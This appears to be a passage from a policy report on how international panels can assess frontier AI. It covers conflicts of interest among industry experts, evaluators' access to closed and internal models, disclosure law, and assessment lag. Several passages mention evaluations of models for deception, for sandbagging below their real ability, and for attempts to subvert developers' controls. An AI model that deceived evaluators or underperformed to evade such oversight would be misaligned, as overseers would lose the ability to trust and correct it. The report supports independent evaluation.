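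The evidence for this is strongest for tobacco, drugs and social media, and much of the technology evidence concerns one company. Frontier developers have sometimes published findings that reflect badly on their own models, as the biological-weapons tests show. The citation data are also inconclusive. Gnewuch and Ruas found that industry-funded papers cite other industry-funded papers more than expected, which fits industrial selection, but the difference was only about 2% and would also arise if companies worked on newer topics than everyone else. Still, selection requires only a funder with a preference and scientists who differ, and AI has both. It also affects panels with no industry members, because they read the same literature as everyone else.

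### Private experts in climate science

Private firms have employed climate experts too. Scientists at Exxon, now ExxonMobil, were modelling the warming effect of fossil fuels by the late 1970s. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared the company scientists' projections from 1977 to 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the method of comparison, which was about as good as the record of independent scientists. Yet the company publicly cast doubt on climate models for years.

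Bak-Coleman and colleagues count ExxonMobil's climate research among the cases in which a company kept its findings to itself and society lost decades. But the company's scientists published some of that research in journals, and a few contributed to IPCC reports. Governments also didn't need Exxon's files to learn that the planet was warming, because university and government scientists could study the same atmosphere and were publishing similar projections. Exxon's private knowledge matters a great deal to whether the company misled people, but much less to whether the IPCC could do its job.

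Climate-risk firms sell banks and insurers estimates of how likely a particular building is to flood or burn. Many keep their methods secret, and some employ very good climate scientists. But they generally start from publicly funded climate models and weather records, then add detail about buildings and terrain. If they all refused to talk to the IPCC, it would lose some useful information about local damage and insurance, but could still write its chapters on how the climate works.

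Both cases show that private firms can have excellent climate expertise, which makes the contrast between climate and AI less sharp. They also show that an expert's employer matters less when outsiders can repeat the work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare technology research to a world in which only oil and gas companies had the data on how fossil fuels affect the climate.

### The ozone panels

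The Montreal Protocol is a harder test, because its assessors involved industry and the treaty succeeded. Governments agreed to it in 1987 to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Companies used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, and to clean electronic circuit boards. The treaty requires its members to review the limits at least every four years, using expert assessments.

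The Scientific Assessment Panel, made up mostly of university and government scientists, reports on the state of the ozone layer. A separate Technology and Economic Assessment Panel reports on whether the users of a chemical can do without it. It has committees for particular uses, such as refrigeration and foams, and many of their members have come from companies that made or used the chemicals. Engineers at these companies had tried the substitutes and knew which ones worked.

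Governments nominate the technology panel's experts, who serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from their employers or governments. Under rules the treaty's members adopted in 2012, experts must disclose their financial and professional interests and may have to stand aside from a question on which they have a conflict. The panel sets out technical options without recommending policy, and governments decide the limits.

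The arrangement worked well for CFCs. The original treaty required developed countries to halve their use by the end of the 1990s. In 1989 the technical experts concluded that CFCs could be cut by about 95% by 2000, and a year later governments agreed to phase them out completely by that date. New evidence of damage to the ozone layer also pushed governments to act, but ministers would have found it hard to ban CFCs if refrigeration engineers had called them irreplaceable.

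Manufacturers had reasons to cooperate. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. CFCs brought in only a small part of its revenue, it expected to sell the substitutes, and a treaty would bind its competitors too. Companies that used CFCs knew limits were coming and needed replacements quickly. Engineers who served on a committee learned what other firms had tried. It was also risky for them to call a substitute impossible, because a competitor on the same committee might already be using it.

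The experts on methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers used to fumigate soil, found it much harder to agree. Many growers had no substitute they liked, and some had a lot to lose from a ban. Governments granted exemptions for years after the official phase-out. The panels' rules were much the same for both chemicals, so the difference suggests that industry's incentives mattered at least as much as the rules.

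Frontier AI resembles methyl bromide more than CFCs in this respect. Developers have no substitute product to sell if governments restrict their models, and no treaty has set a limit they must meet. Answers about AI risk are also harder to check. An engineer can test a new solvent by washing a circuit board and inspecting it, whereas specialists may disagree for years about how likely people are to lose control of an AI system.

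The division between the ozone panels is still worth borrowing. Some questions about AI resemble those the technology panel handles, such as what a safeguard costs, how much it slows a model down, and whether a developer could install it within six months. Industry experts know the answers, and their rivals can contradict them. Judging whether the remaining risk is serious is closer to the scientific panel's work, and an assessment body has good reason to give that task to people whose employers do not sell the models.

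### What to do about industry experts

The simplest rule is to exclude experts employed by private firms. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that the panel's central committee consist of experts with no direct ties to industry or government. The General Assembly instead required only disclosure and a cap on members who share an affiliation. Exclusion works if enough outsiders know the subject and the literature is not itself skewed. Enough outsiders understand much of AI, but not the inner workings of frontier models, and industrial selection could skew the literature. A ban on "direct ties" also leaves it unclear whether to exclude a professor with a company grant or a former employee who has kept some shares. It is therefore reasonable to bar company experts from writing the conclusions, but not from being consulted.

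Disclosing interests takes little effort, and every assessment body should require it. The IPCC's policy does not count a strongly held opinion as a conflict of interest if the person has nothing to gain from it personally, and the IPCC deals with differences of opinion by balancing the author team. But disclosure only helps if it is complete and somebody acts on it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta had named more than a thousand people as recipients of its grants or fellowships, while a database search found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged the company's money. The gap does not show how many recipients failed to disclose their funding, because it compares people with papers and some recipients may have published nothing. Clearer evidence of incomplete disclosure comes from papers in which authors named a company as a funder and then declared that they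 had no competing interests.

The *International AI Safety Report* could disclose more. Bengio and colleagues thank more than 70 informal reviewers by name without giving their employers, so readers cannot tell from the list who works for a developer. They also list NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry, among their civil-society reviewers. A fuller declaration would cover current jobs, shares, past grants and privileged access to models or data. Access is relevant because researchers who depend on a company's goodwill have a reason to avoid offending it.

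Letting companies review drafts without giving them a vote suits AI better than either full membership or exclusion. Reviewers can correct mistakes, and independent writers decide what to do with the corrections. The writers need enough technical knowledge to recognise special pleading, and readers need to see what companies asked for. The IPCC makes this possible by publishing every comment with the authors' reply. Even then, review cannot be relied on to bring out bad news, because a company has more reason to correct an error that makes its model look dangerous than one that makes it look safe. If a draft understates how well a model can hack, for example, its developer may know better and say nothing.

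Public funding addresses the cause more directly, because it produces experts who do not work for the companies. Taufer and colleagues want the US government to fund basic AI research and shared computing over many years. Most of them work at universities that stand to receive some of the money, but their reasoning is sound. They argue that independent evaluators need advanced computing equipment, and that large companies have little incentive to provide it to possible competitors. A one-off purchase of chips would not be enough, because chips go out of date and researchers also need training and support staff.

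Universities can be useful without matching the companies' spending. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that universities cannot compete at the frontier and should concentrate on judging the quality of research and checking whether others can reproduce it. This takes less computing power than training a frontier model, and researchers can rent computing power they do not own, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The recent growth in the number of new PhDs who choose universities should also help. Governments can also hire evaluators directly, as the UK has done at its AI Security Institute. The OECD article suggests that such institutes could relay industry's input to the assessment panel, so that companies would not have to deal with the panel themselves.

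Public funding is the slowest and most expensive of the four measures, but it is the only one that increases the number of independent experts a panel can choose from. Funding alone does not give these experts access to unreleased models, which they can test only with the developer's permission.

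## Studying systems that companies own

Where experts work and who owns what they study are separate problems. If every researcher at OpenAI resigned and took a university post, governments would gain many independent experts on frontier models. But the models would stay on servers that OpenAI controls, and the researchers would need its permission to keep studying them. If the researchers all stayed and OpenAI published its models, training records and test results, outsiders could check the company's claims, even though the best-informed people would still work for it.

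Climate scientists seldom need an owner's permission, because anyone with instruments can measure the atmosphere. Charles David Keeling began recording carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958, and other groups have confirmed the rise with their own equipment. Companies keep some climate data private, such as how much methane leaks from their gas wells, but satellites can now detect large leaks without the operator's consent. The owner of a closed AI model, however, decides who may test it, with which tools, for how long, and often what they may publish. Developers therefore know things about their systems that assessors and governments do not, a gap known as information asymmetry.

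### What evaluators can learn at each level of access

Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access and reveals some of a model's internal signals. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe these three levels of access to the model. They treat information about the model, such as its training data and the developer's own test results, separately, because a company can give extensive access to a model but little information about it, or the reverse.

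| Access | What an evaluator can do | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Can a user get the model to write working attack code? |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word | How close did the model come to a dangerous answer that it did not give? |
| White-box | Inspect all the parameters and computations, and train the model further | Does the model have a dangerous ability that its safety training hides? |
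| Documents, code and training data | Read test records and safeguard designs, and see what the model learned from | Do the developer's tests support its public claims? |

An evaluator with black-box access can test whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen by asking it for help. If the model refuses, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and be following its safety training. Some developers therefore give evaluators a "helpful-only" version without the training to refuse. This removes much of the doubt without exposing the model's internals, but the model might still perform below its real ability. An evaluator with white-box access can train the model a little further on relevant examples and see whether the ability appears. Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce both missed dangers and false alarms.

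Some risks cannot be found by examining the model alone. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that severe harm could begin while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Whether it does depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model and how staff respond to alarming behaviour. Apollo cites a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident arose much earlier in development than the stage at which outsiders have usually tested models. Apollo tests models for deception and so gains if companies accept its argument, but it is hard to see how anyone could check a company's monitoring just by querying its model.

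Evaluators also need enough time with a model. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues, while some outside evaluations run for more than 20 working days. An evaluator with a month can notice that a test is faulty, fix it and run it again. Those testing AI agents need the software around the model as well, because better software can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face made this point and added that reproducing a test may require the model's parameters.

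### Would more panel seats close the gap?

Anyone who doubts that the climate remedies will work for AI can make the following argument:

1. An assessment can weigh only the evidence that its authors can see.
2. Much of the decisive evidence on frontier models stays with the developers.
3. Panel seats and travel funds add readers, not evidence.
4. Those remedies therefore leave this gap open.

#### Assessors can weigh only what they see

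Climate and health assessors also rely on people they trust. IPCC authors use temperature measurements that others took, and a WHO guideline group works from a systematic review, not from each patient's file. An AI panel could likewise cite an evaluator who has seen a developer's private data. But readers who doubt the evaluator usually cannot check that data, as they could check the weather records behind an IPCC report. An AI panel therefore has to know what the evaluators it cites saw, what they asked for and did not get, and what they had to leave out.

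#### The decisive evidence stays with developers

How much outsiders can learn about these systems depends on the question. Developers commonly publish a system card with a major model, a document that describes their tests and the results. They also listen to outside testers. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and the tests of GPT-5 included deception, laboratory planning and hacking. Someone who reads only public documents can learn a good deal about what a released model can do.

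The developer chooses what to summarise, however, and an accurate summary can still leave a wrong impression. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but also thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

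METR (2026) found a different problem in an earlier review, which examined Anthropic's February 2026 report. That report argued that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for the review, and METR also used what it had seen for a previous one, including five passages redacted from a published report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report cited a staff survey that was too small and too loosely worded to show much, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. A panel that simply repeated Anthropic's conclusion would have been right, but without adequate support.

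Open-weight models weaken the premise more than system cards do, since anyone who downloads one has white-box access to it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, estimated that its open-weight V4 model was only three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Researchers can use such models to study general questions about AI models, such as whether a method for detecting deception works at all, and they can repeat each other's experiments for as long as they like.

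Researchers can learn more from open-weight models about what closed models can do than about what they cannot do. If an open-weight model can guide a novice through a dangerous experiment, a stronger closed model probably can too unless its safeguards stop it. An open-weight model's failure at the same task is only weak evidence that a closed model six months ahead would fail. Researchers also cannot use an open-weight model to find out how well a rival company monitors its own systems. Developers seldom release training data along with a model's parameters, so even white-box access leaves some questions about the open-weight model itself unanswered.

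Unreleased models are the hardest for outsiders to study. Outsiders cannot buy even black-box access to a model that a company keeps for its own staff, and they may not know that it exists. However, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, including the raw reasoning that the models write out as they work. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. All four companies took part voluntarily, and the assessment window lasted a month.

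#### Seats add readers, not evidence

New panel members sometimes bring new evidence. A member in Nairobi needs only a subscription to test a chatbot in Swahili, and may find failures that the developer never looked for. Members from more countries will also ask about harms that a team in San Francisco might not think of. But adding members doesn't give the panel access to results that a company keeps in its files. For example, a panel of 400 would have read the same public sentence about Anthropic's research speed as a panel of 40.

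The argument's conclusion is therefore right about training, safeguards and internal models, but too strong about how released models behave and affect their users. Seats and travel funds were never meant to get information out of companies. A panel that wants this information needs a remedy designed to get it, and medicine has one.

### Tamiflu and the full trial reports

Drug companies run many of the trials of their own products and keep the detailed results, which makes it harder to argue that AI differs from the older fields because companies own the evidence. The best-known dispute over such trial results concerned oseltamivir, a flu drug that the Swiss company Roche sells as Tamiflu.

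In the 2000s governments stockpiled Tamiflu against a flu pandemic, and the United Kingdom alone spent £424 million on it. The value of the stockpiles depended heavily on whether the drug prevented pneumonia and hospital stays or only shortened the illness. In 2006 a review for Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews, concluded that the drug reduced complications. Three years later Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed out that this finding rested on an article that pooled ten Roche trials, only two of which had appeared in journals.

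Tom Jefferson and his fellow reviewers asked the article's authors for the data and were referred to Roche. The company offered access under a confidentiality agreement that would also have stopped the reviewers from revealing that it existed, and they refused to sign. In December 2009 they published an update that left out the article's pooled analysis, and they found too little evidence to say whether Tamiflu prevented complications. Roche then promised full reports on the ten trials but sent only parts of them.

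The reviewers wanted the full reports because a journal article covers a trial in a few pages, while the company's report can run to thousands and includes the original plan, the definitions and the side effects. In 2011 the European Medicines Agency, which licenses drugs for the EU, released more than 20,000 pages from its files. The *British Medical Journal* campaigned for the rest. Roche agreed in 2013 to hand over the full reports, about four years after the first request.

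In April 2014 the reviewers published their new results, from 20 trials of Tamiflu. The drug shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, but the reviewers found no good evidence that it reduced hospital admissions. The apparent fall in pneumonia came from unconfirmed cases that patients reported, and it disappeared in trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form. Nausea and vomiting were more common with the drug. In 2015, however, Joanna Dobson and colleagues analysed individual patients' data and found fewer complications and admissions among those who really had the flu. The dispute continued, but because the data had been disclosed, both sides could argue about the same trials.

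#### Why the campaign could succeed

Roche's data were never as closely held as a frontier developer's, because a company must give regulators its trial results before it can sell a drug. The US Food and Drug Administration had examined the Tamiflu trials, and the American label warned that the drug had not been shown to prevent bacterial complications. Independent reviewers and the governments that relied on them lacked the data, but when Roche stalled, the reviewers could ask a public agency for its copies. In AI, only the European Commission has begun to collect anything comparable.

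The reviewers also had a good idea of what was missing, because trials have names, numbers and participating hospitals. Registration has since made gaps easier to find. Leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would publish only trials registered before enrolling patients, and a 2007 US law requires sponsors of most drug trials to register them and post the results, generally within a year of finishing.

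Compliance has been poor. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found in 2020 that, of 4,209 trials due to report results under the US law, 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The government could have fined sponsors more than $10,000 a day but had not fined anyone. In Europe, Goldacre and colleagues found in 2018 that sponsors had reported about half of the trials that were due. Companies had reported 68% of theirs, while universities and other non-commercial sponsors had reported 11%. So disclosure rules can work on firms with something to lose, but they work badly on anyone when nobody enforces them.

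Even when a trial register is badly enforced, a reviewer can see which trials have no results and ask why. An AI panel has no such list, so it cannot tell how many unfavourable tests a developer has left out of a system card. Registering AI tests in advance would help, but registration suits them less well than drug trials, which are hard to hide because they take years and involve hospitals and ethics committees. A developer can run an AI test in an afternoon, change the wording and run it again. A register would probably have to cover only the tests that a company relies on when it decides to release a model or use it internally.

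The difference between AI and medicine here is mainly legal. Patents and secrecy also protect drug companies, but governments require disclosure from companies that want to sell medicines. They could require the same of AI companies, and some have started to.

### What the law now lets governments see

The EU has gone furthest. Its AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to keep technical documentation and supply it when the European Commission asks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce this requirement. It can demand information, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also created a scientific panel, which can ask the Commission to demand information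 the panel needs from a developer. Neither the UN panel nor the IPCC has such a power, though the IPCC has had little need for one.

The Commission still has less power than a drug regulator, because developers don't need its approval before releasing a model. The Act also exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market, so companies could argue that their internal models are exempt. And because the Commission must protect trade secrets, it may be unable to share important information with an international panel.

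A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet the Act's duties. Meta declined to sign it. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to send the Commission a report on the risks of each of their most capable models. They also agree to use independent external evaluators, unless they cannot find qualified ones or the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed.

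The Code entitles evaluators to "appropriate" access without defining it, though it recognises three standards. Charnock and colleagues suggest a meaning for each:

- "Best practice" would mean black-box access and minimal information, which might suit a minor update.
- "The state of the art" would mean grey-box access and substantial information, for a model with a significant jump in ability.
- "More innovative" processes would mean white-box access and comprehensive information, for the largest jumps or when the decision to release depends on the result.

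This is their interpretation, and the Commission does not have to adopt it. Even if it did, a signatory could meet the lowest standard by giving evaluators little more than customers get, but earlier.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments that includes how far outside evaluators took part. It does not require developers to give outside evaluators access. Developers must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The public does not see these summaries, which cover the models outsiders know least about. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the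 full text for five years.

### Evaluators inside the companies

For now, evaluators get deep access mostly by company invitation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and publish their reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes reported that the team had six people, with company equipment, a workspace and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within those categories.

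METR had already been working there since August, and published its results on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks on the study, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and said they would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

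Readers could check little of this. METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the predefined categories in EconoTimes' account. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely, and could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A panel citing the assessment would therefore know that evidence was missing and roughly what kind, but could not judge whether METR had interpreted it correctly. METR itself found much of that evidence open to several interpretations.

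A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment on 27 November. Replying for the company on 4 December, White (2026) refused, saying that the redacted material could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair replied the same day. Byrne (2026) recognised the case against publication but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December for the committee, whose job is to scrutinise such risks. Cochrane's reviewers could take a similar refusal to a regulator that held its own copies of the withheld material, but the committee has no comparable body to turn to.

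#### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internals of AI models). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says they can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay is reasonable when a report describes a weakness that the company hasn't fixed yet, and security researchers often agree to one, but it does more harm when governments are waiting for the result.

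The detailed terms differ between assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact even the evidence behind its conclusions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo can tell readers that it declined.

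Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower arrangement, lasting six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will see at least one internal-only model but may not publish results about it. It will report which requests OpenAI granted or declined, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. The publication ban matters most for an assessment body, because internal-only models have no system card or customer access that it could use instead.

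Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary participation, but thought the pilot broke Altman's promise. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

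#### Voluntary access can stop

A company that gives evaluators access voluntarily can also withdraw it. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute for testing. In a written answer that December, a minister described the institute's relationship with Anthropic as strong and said that the institute still tests the world's most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Both accounts may be accurate, since a voluntary system can cover most models and miss one. An assessment body needs to know which model was missed and why.

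### Security and trade secrets

Developers have two serious reasons for keeping outsiders at a distance. Evaluators could leak dangerous information, and they could leak valuable information.

The security risk grows with access. An evaluator who can study a model's safety filters learns how to get past them, and a thief who steals the parameters has the whole model. Attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole its key to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May others probed its systems but failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either case, but it called both near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. A nonprofit that holds the secrets of several frontier developers would attract more capable attackers.

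Charnock and colleagues answer that companies can give deep access without giving up custody of their models or documents. Evaluators can run white-box tests through a controlled interface that never releases the parameters, or read documents in a room at the company. Other industries also use temporary accounts and logs of who opened which file. These measures take staff time, and some of the more advanced technical ones are still too slow or awkward to use at scale. Even so, the security objection is mainly a reason to choose the place and the tools carefully, and little reason to stop someone from reading a test report on a company laptop.

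The argument for commercial secrecy is harder to dismiss in AI than it was for Tamiflu. A full trial report mostly shows how well a drug works, and a patent usually protects the drug anyway. A rival could use a developer's training methods to build a stronger model, and Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence because it could accelerate other developers. People who worry about AI risk have their own reasons to oppose that acceleration. But a company could use the same argument to hide almost any embarrassing fact about training, and outsiders cannot tell when the company is using it honestly.

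But this is an argument against publishing the evidence, and companies can also share it privately. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that companies routinely open their books to financial auditors and possible buyers under strict terms. They think many details about frontier models should stay confidential, so they do not believe public transparency can be enough. They propose that auditors examine the private material and publish their conclusions with a stated level of assurance, while boards and sometimes regulators receive the full report. Several of the contributors work for organisations that would do the auditing, including METR, Apollo and Transluce. *Frontier AI Auditing* also acknowledges that auditors cannot yet reach the two highest of its four assurance levels. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the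 highest level.

An international panel is badly placed to do this work itself, because companies are harder to persuade to share confidential evidence when a panel's membership is broad. The UN panel's members come from many countries, some of them rivals in AI, and a developer that will not give its secrets to a British parliamentary committee is unlikely to give them to the panel. The panel would do better to rely on a few evaluators with deep access, and to insist that each one state what it saw, what the company withheld, and which conclusions depend on redacted material. METR's table is a usable model for these disclosures. The members would still have to agree on which evaluators to trust, and a government suspicious of American companies may not accept an evaluator in California whose access depends on those companies' consent.

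## A field that changes faster than its assessments

Even an evaluator that every government trusts can test only models that already exist. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to measure one model, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and in May 2026 it had no results yet for several recent releases, including GPT-5.5. An international panel then has to weigh such results and agree on a text, which some people will read a year later, when developers have usually released better models.

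Assessors have to keep up with the subject itself, the research on it, and the evidence of harm. The usual explanation, that AI is fast and climate is slow, doesn't distinguish between them.

### Three speeds

The subject of climate science changes slowly. Carbon dioxide traps heat just as it did in 1990, and old temperature records are valuable because they are old. But the literature grows so quickly that IPCC authors cannot cover most of it. In *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*, Al Khourdajie (2025) reports that the first IPCC report cited the equivalent of 60% of the climate studies in a large index, and the sixth cited around 15%. Authors may have become more selective, which would explain part of the fall, but Al Khourdajie warns that they could also be missing important findings.

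Evidence of climate harm can also appear quickly. In late June 2021 a heatwave killed hundreds of people in western Canada and the north-western United States. By 7 July World Weather Attribution, a group of scientists who study extreme weather, had concluded that the heatwave would have been virtually impossible without human-caused warming. The IPCC published its volume on physical science a month later, but it could use only papers that journals had accepted by 31 January, so it could not assess the heatwave. Other harms, such as the loss of coastal land, take decades because the sea rises slowly.

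AI models change faster than the AI literature, which grew from about 102,000 publications in 2013 to 242,000 in 2023 by Stanford HAI's count, doubling roughly every eight years. Evidence of harm often comes last. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that people need time to fit AI into their work, that effects on productivity take time to appear, and that researchers then have to collect and analyse the data. Early results can also conflict. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a relative fall of about 15% in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, but also Danish data that show almost no effect. Both results reflect how people used older models.

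Reviewers can use AI to keep up with the reading. The UN panel reports that AI may have cut the work of screening papers by about 60% in some settings. In September 2025, Al Khourdajie thought such tools could not yet judge a study's quality or weigh conflicting findings. Newer models may be better at this, but reviewers still have to wait for effects on employment to appear.

### Assessment lag

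The assessment lag is the age of a report's latest evidence when someone relies on it. It starts when authors stop accepting new papers and continues to grow while they draft and revise, and for as long as the report stays in use.

How much this matters depends on how far the field has moved in the meantime. For AI, the best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and security tasks, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. It measures how difficult a task the agent can manage rather than how long the agent works, which is usually much less time than a person would need.

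In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, the start of the record, and every 130.8 days since 2023. The UN panel gives a range of four to seven months. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reports that the update puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

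If the lag is L months and the horizon doubles every D months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) before the reader sees the report. The table applies this formula to a yearly report and to a five-year IPCC cycle.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 doublings, about 3-fold | 8.6 doublings, about 380-fold |
| 4 months | 3 doublings, 8-fold | 15 doublings, about 33,000-fold |
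| 3.6 months (latest) | 3.3 doublings, about 10-fold | 16.7 doublings, about 100,000-fold |

These numbers illustrate the scale of the problem and are not a forecast. A task 33,000 times longer than a five-hour one would take one person about 80 working years, so nobody could test a model on it.

A tenfold rise in the time horizon also does not mean a tenfold rise in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that, between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for developers than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

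The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the calculation while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The measure is less informative about ordinary work. METR's original tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Faisal gives these internal horizons as about 16 and nine minutes, respectively. Some of this gap is expected,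 because employees' requests are vaguer and depend on knowledge of the project. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October. An assessor who used the table to estimate change in real workplaces would probably overstate it.

### How one figure aged

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Faisal reports that by November, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

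"Reliably" is a stricter standard than success half the time, so the two figures don't show that agents became 80 times better. A fairer comparison starts with Claude Opus 4.5, which had the longest measured horizon in mid-January. It succeeded about half the time on tasks of around five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). If the November figure uses the same standard, the horizon rose about eightfold in ten months, though METR changed its set of tasks in between. METR has found very similar trends at 50% and 80% success, so the half hour in the February report might now be closer to four hours.

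Even forecasters who knew about the trend were surprised. In January Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. Within two months Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. That measurement was rough, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By May METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added longer tasks, but the times humans need to complete them are mostly estimates.

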